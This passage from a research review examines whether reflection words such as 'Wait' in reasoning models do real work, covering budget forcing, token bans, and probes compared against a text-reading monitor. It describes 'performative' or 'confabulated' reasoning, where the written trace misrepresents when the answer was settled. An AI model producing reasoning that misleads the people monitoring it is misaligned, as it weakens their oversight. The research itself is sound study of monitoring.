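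Wu concludes that cutting models off early accounts for most of the scaling curve, and perhaps all of it. On this reading, the curve mainly shows that models do worse when interrupted, and its upper end is roughly the accuracy they would have reached if left alone. With only a third of its original output, s1 could still answer some problems correctly, while the ordinary models began to fail once the limit was about 100 tokens below what they needed.

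Wu then tested "Wait" on its own. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's traces, attempted the 30 problems three times. After one "Wait", it kept its answer 98.9% of the time, changing one answer out of 90, and its accuracy stayed at 77.8%. The changed answer must therefore have been wrong both before and after, so "Wait" corrected none of the 20 wrong answers. After a second "Wait", accuracy was still 77.8%, and 55.6% of the responses repeated the previous one word for word.

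DeepSeek-V3 repeated itself even more, in 86.7% of cases. Some models began with a phrase like "Let's re-check this" and then gave the same solution again, which Wu calls fake reflection. When the copied solution is wrong, this is about as clear a case of performative deliberation as one can find from text alone. The two ordinary Qwen models gained 2 to 3 points after two "Waits", but they had started below 16%.

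Budget forcing continues an open trace, but for every model except s1, Wu added "Wait" to the response and sent the whole conversation back to the model. A model may be more likely to repeat itself when its input includes a finished response.

### Why answers flip back and forth

In one of Wu's examples, a model must choose the larger of 9.11 and 9.8. It first answers 9.11. After "Wait", it aligns the decimal places and correctly switches to 9.8. After another "Wait", it again compares the decimals correctly, but then returns to 9.11 on the false grounds that 9.11 has the larger whole-number part.

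s1 did the same on AIME. With one "Wait" it solved one of two borderline problems, and with two it solved the other one instead. Beyond four, its score went up and down because its answer to a single problem kept changing.

The repair rate *r* and the spoiling rate *s* used earlier explain why this happens. If both stay the same at every "Wait", accuracy moves towards the same value wherever it starts:

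long-run accuracy = r / (r + s)

With invented rates of 10% for *r* and 5% for *s*, that value is about 67%. A model that starts at 50% gains 2.5 points from the first "Wait", while one that starts at 80% loses 2 points. Even after accuracy settles, individual answers keep changing from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Someone who knew the right answers could stop a trace when its answer was right, but a program that only counts "Waits" can't tell when that is.

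### Gains from wider variance

Forcing a model to keep thinking can raise its accuracy at first and then sharply lower it. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, tested three models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's traces. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as its average trace grew from 385 tokens to 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000 tokens.

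Ghosal and colleagues argue that even the early gain is an illusion, because "Wait" makes the model's answers more varied without making its reasoning better. To see how that could raise accuracy, imagine that answers are numbers on a line and follow a normal distribution centred on 1, while the correct region runs from −0.5 to 0.5. The typical answer is then wrong. If σ is the spread (the standard deviation) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of correct answers is:

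hit rate = Φ((0.5 − 1) / σ) − Φ((−0.5 − 1) / σ)

With a spread of 0.5, about 16% of answers fall in the correct region. The rate rises to 24% with a spread of 1, then drops to 13% with a spread of 3, because most answers now land far from the region on either side. The mean stays at 1 in all three cases, so the typical answer does not improve. This is a simplified version of their model, which uses a bell-shaped reward instead of a fixed correct region.

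If the distribution is instead centred on 0, inside the correct region, widening it can only lower the hit rate, which falls from 68% to 38% and then to 13%. So the theory predicts that forcing will help mainly on questions that a model usually gets wrong.

To test the idea, Ghosal and colleagues sampled several answers after each "Wait" and used entropy to measure how varied they were. On GSM8K, the smallest model's entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as its traces grew from 385 to about 6,100 tokens. On MATH-500, accuracy rose by 1.5 points with a small increase in entropy but fell with a much larger one.

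These measurements fit the theory, but they would also fit real checking. If a model always gives the same wrong answer to a question, and "Wait" leads it to find the error half the time, its answers become more varied and its accuracy rises because it is correcting the error. Comparing the most common answer over many forced traces could distinguish the two explanations, since correcting errors should eventually make the right answer the most common one, while random variation shouldn't. The theory is more convincing about the later decline, when a model that had nearly settled on an answer ends up giving many different ones.

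### Models that already reflect

The models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's output learned from far more traces than s1 did and already check their work often, so it is less obvious that they need to be forced to continue. In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) forced three of them to continue up to 20 times within a limit of 32,000 tokens. They measured accuracy over 128 attempts per problem, so their figures are much steadier than those from a single run. LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

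| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 29.3% → 24.6% | 23.6% → 19.9% | 33.9% → 33.4% | 19.2% → 17.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.4% → 50.1% | 40.5% → 35.1% | 50.7% → 47.8% | 37.9% → 36.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 68.9% → 70.2% | 52.8% → 52.6% | 55.6% → 56.8% | 51.5% → 51.9% |

The two smaller models did worse on all four tests. On AIME 2024, the smallest model's average trace grew from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens as the number of forced continuations increased, and its accuracy fell steadily.

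One of its traces shows how this can happen. The model solves a geometry problem correctly, getting 113, and keeps that answer through two forced continuations. On the third, it reopens parts of the problem it had already worked out, notes that its new results conflict, and answers 15 anyway.

Aghajohari and colleagues suggest that an outside push makes such models second-guess themselves, because they already check and backtrack on their own. This explanation doesn't account for the 14-billion-parameter model's slight gains on three of the four tests, since that model learned the same habits from the same source. Perhaps the larger model is better at returning to a right answer after reconsidering it. Wu found no change in accuracy for the 32-billion-parameter version, which fits that pattern.

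Forcing might seem better suited to a model that has learned to stop too soon. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) produced such models through reinforcement learning with a strict length limit. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics, capping attempts at about 4,000 tokens and giving no reward to an attempt that hit the cap without an answer. At that limit, the trained model beat the original by 34.8 points on AIME. When both could use 64,000 tokens, it trailed by 30.2 points, and it wrote only about 5,000 tokens on average while the original wrote 27,300.

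If the trained model had merely learned to stop early, forcing it to continue with "Wait" should have recovered some of the lost accuracy. Zavidnyi and colleagues did this up to four times, which added about 2,600 tokens per response. Accuracy at the 64,000-token limit didn't change on AIME, but rose by 2.7 points on GPQA Diamond and 5.0 on LiveCodeBench. They conclude that training had changed how the model reasons as well as when it stops. The AIME result only partly supports this, because even the forced traces were less than a third as long as the original model's. The test doesn't show how accurate the trained model would be if another method made it reason at that length.

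In the same study, cutting the model off was far more useful than making it continue. With about 4,100 tokens per question, the original model answered only 4.0% of the GPQA questions correctly, because it was usually still writing when it reached the limit. When a program ended the trace and asked for an answer, accuracy rose to 60.3%. This is consistent with Wu, who compared interrupted traces with finished ones. A forced early answer is usually worse than letting the model finish, but much better than no answer.

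### Second looks at wrong answers

In most of these tests, the majority of answers were already right or never changed, which can hide a model's ability to repair errors. In *EDGE-GRPO*, Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore kept only the questions that a model had answered wrongly. They appended "Wait!", "Hmm", "Let's check it again!" or "Something is wrong here" to the wrong answer and let the model continue.

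Averaged over the four prompts, most models corrected fewer than 5% of their wrong answers, and none corrected more than 10%. Models fine-tuned on R1's traces did best. One of the prompts states outright that there is a mistake, so the low rate can't be due only to models failing to detect that one exists.

This test measures *r* but not *s*, because it included no right answers to spoil. For a model that starts at 80% accuracy, repairing 5% of its wrong answers adds only one percentage point, and spoiling 1.25% of its right answers would cancel that gain.

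The test questions were also selected to be hard for each model. A fresh attempt at the same questions might have succeeded just as rarely, or more often. Without that comparison, it isn't clear whether reflection caused the few repairs or explains why there were so few.

Zhang and colleagues take the result as a reason to add outside help during training. In one version of their method, a model that answered wrongly got a reflection prompt. In another, the prompt sometimes came with the correct answer, or a reference solution replaced the model's response. With the rest of the method unchanged, the second version raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 45.8% to 48.1% for a small Qwen model, and from 45.7% to 49.3% for a larger one.

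### A learned replacement for "Wait"

"Wait" is an ordinary English word that happens to work as a signal to continue, so a better signal may exist. Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025), in *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, looked for one by adding a new token to a model's vocabulary. They started the new token with the embedding of "Wait" (the list of numbers that represents it in the model). They then used reinforcement learning to adjust only the new token's embedding, rewarding correct answers and correct formatting.

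Ringel and colleagues tested the learned token on three models fine-tuned on R1's traces, with up to three forced continuations. Each cell of the table lists accuracy without forcing, with "Wait", and with the learned token. To test beyond mathematics, they used 16 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, all multiple-choice questions on symbolic, logical or common-sense reasoning.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | BIG-Bench Hard |
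|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 78.1 / 80.1 / 83.7 | 79.9 / 81.2 / 82.5 | 23.9 / 23.9 / 24.1 | 45.7 / 47.6 / 47.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 88.8 / 91.7 / 94.9 | 89.4 / 92.2 / 92.9 | 46.1 / 47.2 / 46.8 | 71.1 / 73.9 / 74.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 78.4 / 84.9 / 93.8 | 79.6 / 86.0 / 90.0 | 35.7 / 38.4 / 41.3 | 79.7 / 82.0 / 83.7 |

Both forms of forcing helped on the easier mathematics but did little on AIME, except with the Llama model. "Wait" also added 1.9 to 2.8 points on BIG-Bench Hard, so its benefit isn't limited to correcting arithmetic slips. The learned token did only slightly better than "Wait" on that benchmark for the two Qwen models, perhaps because it was trained only on mathematics.

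These results look much better for "Wait" than those of Aghajohari and colleagues, who used two of the same models. The number of continuations probably explains much of the difference. Three "Waits" barely changed the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score, while up to 20 lowered it by four points.

In one GSM8K trace, the smallest model is asked for the weekly income of a farm that produces 252 eggs a day and sells them at $2 a dozen. It gets $7,938. After the learned token, it writes "no, let me try that again" and arrives at the correct $294. Across the tests, the first words after the token often began a check or a fresh start. For the smallest model, about 7% of GSM8K answers were right only with the token, and about 2% only without it. The token therefore fixed roughly a third of the wrong answers and spoiled fewer than 3% of the right ones. This ratio is far better than the one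 implied by Zhang and colleagues' figures, though the problems were easier.

A token with no meaning in English thus improved accuracy more than "Wait", while an explicit instruction helped less. When Ringel and colleagues appended "Critique your previous step and try again", accuracy mostly stayed close to the level without forcing, and the smallest model lost two points on GSM8K. If these phrases worked through their meaning, the instruction should have helped most. The functional view's explanation, that checks often follow "Wait" in the training traces, is likelier. But the result also supports the separability view's claim that other signals can have the same effect.

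The measured effect of "Wait" depended on how answers were scored. It lowered the smallest model's GSM8K accuracy from 66.0% to 62.9% when Ringel and colleagues counted only answers in the required format, but raised it from 78.1% to 80.1% when a language model also graded the answers that a program couldn't read. Forcing had made the model less likely to format its answer properly, so accuracy fell under the strict count even though the model's reasoning hadn't become worse. The strict count overstated the learned token's effect on reasoning, because much of the gain came from better formatting.

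### What to compare forcing with

Forcing uses extra tokens, so it should be compared with another method that uses the same number. The simplest is majority voting: let the model attempt the question several times independently and take the most common answer. On GSM8K, with 16,000 tokens per question, Ghosal and colleagues found that forcing lowered their smallest model's accuracy by 11.8 points compared with ordinary use, while voting raised it by 10.1.

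That is the least favourable budget for forcing, which had peaked at about 1,100 tokens. But 1,100 tokens are enough for fewer than three ordinary attempts, too few for a vote to achieve much. So the result shows that forcing is a poor use of a large token budget, but it is weaker evidence about a single "Wait".

Muennighoff and colleagues found that one long trace beat voting in their main comparison, as they had expected, but the votes came from the ordinary Qwen model and the long traces from s1, so the difference includes the effect of fine-tuning. When they later ran s1 in parallel, with a second model steering the search towards promising steps, the parallel runs did better than one long trace. That comparison is also flawed, because s1 exceeded its maximum input length on 12 of the 30 problems when they asked for the longest traces.

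Forcing seems most likely to help when a program uses it a few times at most, on problems where the model's errors are slips it can fix. It also needs enough wrong answers to correct, so it should help more on questions where the model is uncertain, as d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found with their requests to reconsider. On competition problems, the gains are mostly no more than a problem or two. With only 30 problems in a test, even an average over 16 attempts at each can be off by several percentage points, as Aghajohari and colleagues show for AIME 2025.

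Comparing forcing with a vote over independent attempts shows whether forcing is worth the extra compute, but not whether "Wait" made the model re-examine anything. A test of re-examination should compare "Wait" with a neutral phrase such as "Next," followed by the same amount of text, and count wrong answers corrected separately from right answers spoiled. Voting also requires answers that a program can match against one another, which is easy for competition problems with whole-number answers but not for essays or proofs. For those, a fresh attempt of the same length would be the better control.

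## Removing reflection words

A program can also do the opposite of forcing and stop a model from ever writing "Wait", to see whether its accuracy falls.

### How a ban works

Before a model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, *z*. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token) = exp(z of that token) / (sum of exp(z) over all tokens)

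Token suppression sets the score of every banned token to minus infinity before the scores are converted to probabilities. The banned tokens then have zero probability, and the other probabilities grow in proportion. For example, if a model gives "Wait" a probability of 60%, "So" 25% and "Let" 15% (invented values), banning "Wait" raises "So" to 62.5% and "Let" to 37.5%. The ban doesn't change the model's hidden state at that point, including any sign of an error, but the model has to continue with a different token.

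Models write some words in several tokens. In an example from Yu and colleagues, "Alternatively" takes three, and the program blocks the third only when the model has just written the first two. Blocking all three tokens everywhere would interfere with other words that contain them.

### NoWait

Wang and colleagues call their version NoWait. It bans 17 words, including "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "but", "however", "check", "verify", "again" and "another". NoWait blocks every token that contains one of them, so "wait" also covers "Wait" and "WAIT". On its own, this rule would ban "know", which contains "now", so Wang and colleagues removed unreasonable matches by hand, such as "Ohio" for "oh".

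Their main test used three models trained with reinforcement learning and five runs per benchmark. AMC 2023 is an easier competition than AIME. The table gives accuracy without and with the ban, and how much the ban shortened the output.

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% (30% shorter) | 73.3% → 71.3% (16%) | 66.7% → 68.0% (31%) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% (28%) | 70.0% → 69.3% (26%) | 59.3% → 62.7% (23%) |
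| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% (13%) | 81.3% → 83.3% (16%) | 66.7% → 64.4% (14%) |

QwQ's two-point loss on AIME 2024 is only three answers out of 150, from five runs of 30 problems. Some of the gains may come from traces that now finish within the token limit, because Wang and colleagues counted any trace that reached 32,768 tokens as wrong. Still, these models clearly don't need the 17 words for competition mathematics, although they do need to reason. When a prompt told QwQ to skip its reasoning, its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell to 46.7%.

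In one pair of traces on an AMC problem, without the ban, Qwen3-32B worked through much the same algebra five times, with remarks like "let me check again" in between. Under the ban, it dropped the repetition but still rejected a false root and tested its solution in both original equations.

The ban reduces accuracy more on questions about images. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, a model that reasons about pictures, lost accuracy on all four image benchmarks. On EMMA-mini, one of the four, its accuracy fell from 34.8% to 27.5%, a loss of about a fifth of its right answers, while its output shrank by 60%. Wang and colleagues' claim that NoWait saves tokens without making models less useful is therefore better supported for mathematics than for images.

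### Models that learned by imitation

Wang and colleagues also tried the ban on three smaller Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, which had learned to reason from a stronger model's output. On AMC 2023 their scores fell about as much as Qwen3-32B's. On AIME 2024 they fell by more than 5 points, and on AIME 2025 by more than 12. Wang and colleagues think models trained this way depend on the structure that reflection words give a trace, because the traces they learned from had that structure. But these models were also smaller than Qwen3-32B, and a small model may be worse at finding another way to continue.

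Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, provide evidence that size isn't the whole explanation. They banned nine words, including "wait", "maybe", "actually" and "check", in two models fine-tuned on R1's traces, and accuracy fell by around 10%. The larger model has 32 billion parameters, as many as QwQ-32B. The models sometimes used phrases like "hold on", "let me verify" or "another way to see this" instead of the banned words.

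To rule out such substitutes, Kim and colleagues told each model to solve problems without expressing doubt, collected 800 traces with correct answers, and fine-tuned the model on them. After this training, the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 dropped from 80.0% to 43.3%.

The comparison exaggerates the loss, so it supports the functional view less strongly than it seems to. The original model scored 50.0%, 70.0% or 80.0% depending on the sampling settings, and Kim and colleagues compared against the highest of these. Fine-tuning on 800 examples can also make a model worse whatever the examples contain. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned various models on 800 traces full of expressed doubt, some improved greatly and others got much worse. Losing a reflection word in training does not always reduce accuracy either, since the model that Kou and colleagues had taught to write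 "wait" became more accurate as reinforcement learning erased the word.

### A longer list and a short limit

Yu and colleagues listed 35 markers, including a few repeats. The list includes "wait", "hmm" and "oops", as well as everyday words such as "I", "we", "let" and "using", but omits "but", "check" and "verify". They tested two small models fine-tuned on R1's traces. The table shows how often a single answer was right, and includes results for control bans on random and equally common words. MMLU-Pro is a large set of questions from academic subjects.

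| Model and benchmark | No ban | Reflection words banned | Random words banned | Equally common words banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, BIG-Bench Hard | 63.7% | 66.0% | 61.5% | 64.9% |
| 7B, MMLU-Pro | 38.7% | 41.5% | 39.0% | 39.4% |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 21.6% | 23.4% | 20.1% | 20.5% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 91.2% | 89.5% | 88.8% | 88.4% |
| 1.5B, BIG-Bench Hard | 28.0% | 28.5% | 25.7% | 27.5% |
| 1.5B, MMLU-Pro | 7.7% | 8.9% | 8.8% | 8.2% |
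| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 15.1% | 10.1% | 7.3% | 10.0% |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 78.6% | 75.6% | 74.6% | 74.4% |

The larger model gained on three benchmarks and lost on GSM8K, while the smaller one lost on both mathematics tests.

Yu and colleagues stopped every response at 4,096 tokens, which favours any method that shortens traces. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, tested the same 7B model with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. Its AIME 2024 responses averaged some 13,800 tokens, and it solved 50.8% of the problems. The shorter limit therefore probably cut off many of the traces behind the 21.6% in the table, and a ban could raise that score just by letting more of them finish. On GSM8K, the 7B model's responses averaged only about 1,500 tokens, so the shorter limit should rarely matter, and the ban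 lowered accuracy for both models. The ban also lowered the smaller model's AIME score by five points, even though the limit favours shorter traces, so the limit doesn't explain all the results.

The controls don't settle much either. The random list includes "total", "result", "first" and "next", and the lists of equally common words include "that", "number" and "problem", all of which are hard to avoid when writing out a calculation. The comparison shows that models can do without reflection words more easily than ordinary vocabulary, which would also be expected if the performance view were correct. On BIG-Bench Hard, banning equally common words gave the larger model about half the gain that banning reflection words did.

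Yu and colleagues also tried prompting the model to use formal, objective language and avoid a list of words. This gave the biggest improvement for the smaller model on BIG-Bench Hard, from 28.0% to 33.1%. But on MMLU-Pro, the instruction could make "wait" more frequent, so the word's absence can't explain such gains. A general change of style is a more likely cause.

### Checking in other words

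To find out whether models stopped reflecting, Yu and colleagues had a language model sort the responses by whether they contained any verification or reconsideration. When the 7B model worked on GSM8K under token suppression, almost all of its reflective responses remained reflective. The instruction to write formally removed visible reflection from many responses, and accuracy fell further, to 87.7%. Losing the checks may therefore have lowered accuracy more than losing the words did, though the instruction could have changed other things as well.

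The apple problem is the clearest case of a correction under the ban. The model explains that its first answer "didn't account for the sister's apples", starting with "But", a word that NoWait bans and Yu and colleagues allow. So a ban's effect depends on how many words it leaves available for introducing a correction.

"Rereading the problem" can be as empty as "Wait", however, so a count of reflection without markers may include performative deliberation of its own.

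### Words at information peaks

The evidence seems to point the other way in Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*. They estimated how much the model's hidden state at each token reveals about the correct answer. The measure they had in mind, mutual information, is zero when two quantities are unrelated and grows as one tells more about the other. Most tokens scored low, but a few stood out. They counted a token as a peak if its score *m* satisfied

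m > Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1)

where the middle half of the trace's scores lie between Q1 and Q3. If those were 1.0 and 1.4 (invented values), a peak would be anything above 2.0. Peaks made up at most 5% of tokens, and the words there were often "So", "Hmm", "Wait" and "Therefore". Banning these words significantly reduced accuracy in mathematics. Banning the same number of randomly chosen other tokens made little difference.

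The peaks are weaker evidence about "wait" than they seem. Qian and colleagues measure the hidden state from which the model is about to choose the word, so the information is present before the word appears, and banning the word doesn't delete that information. The traces they analysed also averaged only about 500 tokens, which suggests that they looked mainly at the openings of much longer traces, before most re-examination would occur.

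Their list also mixes reflection words with words used in ordinary logic. They cut it to 15 words for a related experiment that forced models to continue, and only four of those, "Hmm", "Wait", "But" and "Maybe", suggest doubt. The rest include "So", "Since", "Therefore", "If" and "Let". Removing these words takes away a model's usual ways of drawing a conclusion or introducing a variable, so a drop in accuracy is not evidence that the model needed to reflect.

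If they drew the other tokens from the whole vocabulary, most would be tokens that a mathematics solution never uses. Banning those would do no harm, so reflection words would look vital by comparison. Yu and colleagues' control has the opposite flaw, because it banned words that any solution needs and so made reflection words look expendable.

As Qian and colleagues banned more words, accuracy didn't fall steadily and sometimes briefly rose. They noticed that a model unable to write "Wait" might write "But wait" instead, because the capitalised and lower-case forms are different tokens. NoWait's matching rule prevents this substitution.

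### Why the results differ

The loss of accuracy seems to depend on how many ways of expressing doubt a ban leaves. Liu and colleagues banned only "wait", and only where the model gave it a probability below a chosen threshold, because they had found that reflections that only affirm earlier work tend to begin with less probable words. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a threshold of 0.7 made responses 11% shorter and left average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks at 88.2%. At 0.9, which allows only the most confident uses of "wait", the average fell to 87.2%, and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 70.4% to 66.3%. The same model's accuracy fell by around 10% when Kim and colleagues banned nine words at all times. The two studies sampled and averaged differently, but it makes sense that removing hesitant uses of "wait" does little harm, removing confident ones does more, and banning the alternatives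 as well increases the loss.

Kim and colleagues offer a reason why many reflection words can be removed with little harm. They sampled 320 responses from four reasoning models in which the model expressed doubt with no visible error to prompt it. Another language model judged the reasoning up to that point to be wrong in only about 24% of cases. In the rest, the model was questioning sound reasoning, and preventing this by banning reflection words saves tokens without losing a correction.

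They also argue that doubt must appear in the text to have any effect, because a model builds only on the tokens it has written. This claim is too strong, since later positions can also draw on the hidden states of earlier ones. A model could detect an error without writing that it has done so, then correct it a few steps later.

If banning a reflection word leaves accuracy intact, that shows only that the model doesn't need the word to stay accurate. It doesn't show that the checks that used to follow the word were fake, because the model may still be making them without it. A drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the word had been prompting checks either, because a ban also pushes the model into phrasing that it would rarely choose and may handle badly.

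It would be more informative to insert one wrong number into a model's working, let the model continue with and without the ban, and compare how often it corrects the error. If it corrected the error equally often, the model would not need the banned word to check its work or to score well. If corrections became rarer while ordinary accuracy held, the word had been helping the model correct errors in a way that most problems don't require. None of the studies described here combines a ban with planted errors, though experiments that alter whole steps of a trace come close.

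## Whether the model has already settled on its answer

Forcing or banning a word changes the text, so it does not show what the model was doing when it wrote the word unprompted. Researchers can instead leave the reasoning trace unchanged and estimate, at each point, which answer the model will give. If a model writes "Wait, let me reconsider" long after its answer has stopped changing, the phrase is at least misleading about how likely the answer is to change.

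Boppana and colleagues did this for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. The questions had four options and came from MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, and GPQA Diamond. They predicted each final answer from the beginning of the trace in three ways.

One was an attention probe, which uses a learned weighting of the hidden states of all the tokens so far to assign a probability to each option. Its top choice matched R1's final answer 88.0% of the time on unseen MMLU questions, averaged over all positions in the trace. A simpler probe that used only the latest token reached 31.9%, not much better than guessing.

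The second method, early answering, cut the trace short, added the marker that ends it, began an answer, and then compared the probabilities the model gave to the four answer letters. The third used a monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the partial trace and named the option the model seemed to favour. It was instructed not to solve the question itself and to reply "N/A" if the text showed no clear preference.

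On MMLU, the probe and early answering were far ahead of the monitor from the start. When R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, the probe put R1's confidence in one option above 90% before R1 had written a word. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On GPQA Diamond, R1's curves for all three methods started low and rose together.

### The performativity rate

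To put a number on this, Boppana and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy and compared the slopes at every 5% of the trace:

performativity rate = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

Suppose the probe's accuracy rises in a straight line from 80% to 95% over the trace, while the monitor's rises from 20% to 95% (invented values). If the whole trace has length 1, the slopes are 0.15 and 0.75, and the rate is their difference, 0.60. A rate near zero means the answer becomes readable in the text about as fast as it does inside the model.

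| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Early answering against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

R1's rate differs sharply between easy and hard questions. GPT-OSS's differs much less, and its rate on the hard questions is still about half its rate on the easy ones. GPT-OSS's rate on the hard questions is also less reliable, because the researchers trained the probes on MMLU and reused them on GPQA Diamond, where the GPT-OSS probe predicted the final answer only 50.7% of the time.

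The rate can be zero even when the text never gives the answer away. This would happen if the probe stayed at 90% throughout and the monitor at 30%, because both slopes would be zero. The curves are therefore more informative than the rate. Some of the gap between the probe and the monitor on MMLU also comes from the monitor's instructions, since a cautious reader has nothing to report when a trace begins by describing each option. The gap measures how much the text discloses, so it doesn't establish that going through the options was useless.

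### Are "aha" moments genuine?

The abstract of *Reasoning Theater* says that backtracking and "aha" moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts in belief. The paper's results support a weaker claim.

Boppana and colleagues classed a trace as highly confident if the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or above throughout, which was true of 215 of R1's 522 MMLU traces. Those traces contained 0.020 inflection points (backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations) per step, against 0.045 in the rest. For GPT-OSS the rates were 0.053 and 0.096. Given R1's overall rate of 0.038, roughly one in seven of its inflection points occurred in a highly confident trace. Confidence in the other traces may have shifted only slightly, because a single dip to 89% was enough to put a trace in that group.

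The count may also leave out confirmatory reflection, which makes up most of what models write after a first answer. Gemini labelled the inflection points and was told to flag only "genuine course changes", so it might not have counted a "Wait, let me double-check" that leads straight back to the same result. The finding therefore provides little evidence about this kind of reflection.

Stronger evidence would be a match in timing between reconsideration in the text and shifts in the probe's reading. In one trace about Python, R1 first favours an answer that fits Python 2. At step 38 its text points out that the question specifies Python 3, and the answer changes in both the text and the probe's reading at about the same time. To see whether this was typical, the researchers looked for jumps of 20 percentage points in the probe's top answer and for inflection points within ten steps of them.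 On MMLU, R1 was twice as likely to reconsider after a jump as after a stretch without one. R1 did not show this pattern on GPQA Diamond, and the direction of GPT-OSS's results differed between the two datasets. The results also changed with other window lengths and thresholds.

Boppana and colleagues, most of whom work at Goodfire, make a more careful claim in a summary on the company's website. They write that reflection is associated with uncertainty at the level of whole responses, but that individual moments of reflection don't reliably coincide with shifts in confidence. The data support this, although hard questions could produce both the uncertainty and the reflection without one causing the other.

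### What a probe picks up

A probe that predicts the final answer may be detecting something other than a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that just before a model writes a candidate's name, its hidden state must contain the information needed to write it. They used puzzles in which a model considers several candidates, and trained separate probes for the next candidate it would mention and for its final answer. Just before Qwen3.5-4B first mentioned a wrong candidate, the probes identified that candidate 96.6% of the time (guessing would give about 23%) and the final answer 22.1% of the time (guessing would give about 19%). The probe could not read the final answer sixteen tokens before the model stated its conclusion, but identified it 85.7% of the time at the last token before the statement.

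This is a serious problem for probes that look at one token, but less so for the attention probe. Han and colleagues tested a setting much closer to that of Boppana and colleagues, in which a reasoning model answered MMLU questions and the probe saw the whole trace so far. They found the opposite, with the final answer much more readable than the next mention. Upcoming words are also unlikely to explain why a probe is confident before the trace begins.

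A model may also hold information that it doesn't use. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) trained probes that could read the carries well from a model's hidden states as it added numbers. But when Dalton replaced some of those hidden states with ones from a matching sum with the opposite carry, none of 64 attempts gave the answer that the new carry implied. A more elaborate method succeeded at most 12.5% of the time. Dalton acknowledges that the replacements may have been in the wrong place, but being able to read a carry from the hidden states doesn't show that it determines the model's answer.

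Evidence that models decide early is stronger for simpler choices. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would call an external tool. The early state also influences the choice. Pushing the hidden states along the direction that separates the two decisions reversed the choice in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the model often justified the new choice in its reasoning. But whether to call a tool is a yes-or-no question, and a model can't settle a long calculation the same way.

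Not all decisions form early. *Why2Speak* (2026) tested how well a probe could predict whether a model would act or abstain. It measured this by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other (0.5 is guessing). The AUROC was 0.64 to 0.68 through the first three-quarters of the reasoning, no better than a prediction from text alone, and 0.976 at the end. The paper concludes that the decision forms late, though Han and colleagues' argument implies that some of the final jump could come from the model being about to write its choice.

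### A guess still under test

Even if the probe correctly identifies an answer the model favours early, the model may still be testing that answer. If a model is 95% confident and its confidence is accurate, five in a hundred such answers are wrong. Further reasoning that corrects two of them without spoiling any right answers is worthwhile, even though it would seem to do nothing in the other 95 cases.

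To estimate what the rest of the trace contributes, one can stop the model as soon as the probe reaches 95% confidence and take the probe's choice as the answer. With R1 on MMLU, this saved 67.7% of the tokens and kept 96.7% of the accuracy, so it lost about one right answer in thirty on the questions where the reasoning looked most performative. Some of those losses may be the probe's mistakes. On GPQA Diamond, the rule saved 33.4% of the tokens and lost no accuracy. Boppana and colleagues concede in their summary that it may be rational for a confident model to keep reasoning if only accuracy counts. They add that by "performative" they don't mean deceptive.

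In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) reach a more sceptical conclusion after testing nine models on seven sets of questions. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output stage to hidden states from earlier layers to see which tokens those states favour. They counted the model as committed once the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, and compared this with whether the correct answer had appeared in the text. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps. Of the mismatches, 58.0% were what the paper calls confabulated steps, during which the probability barely changed.

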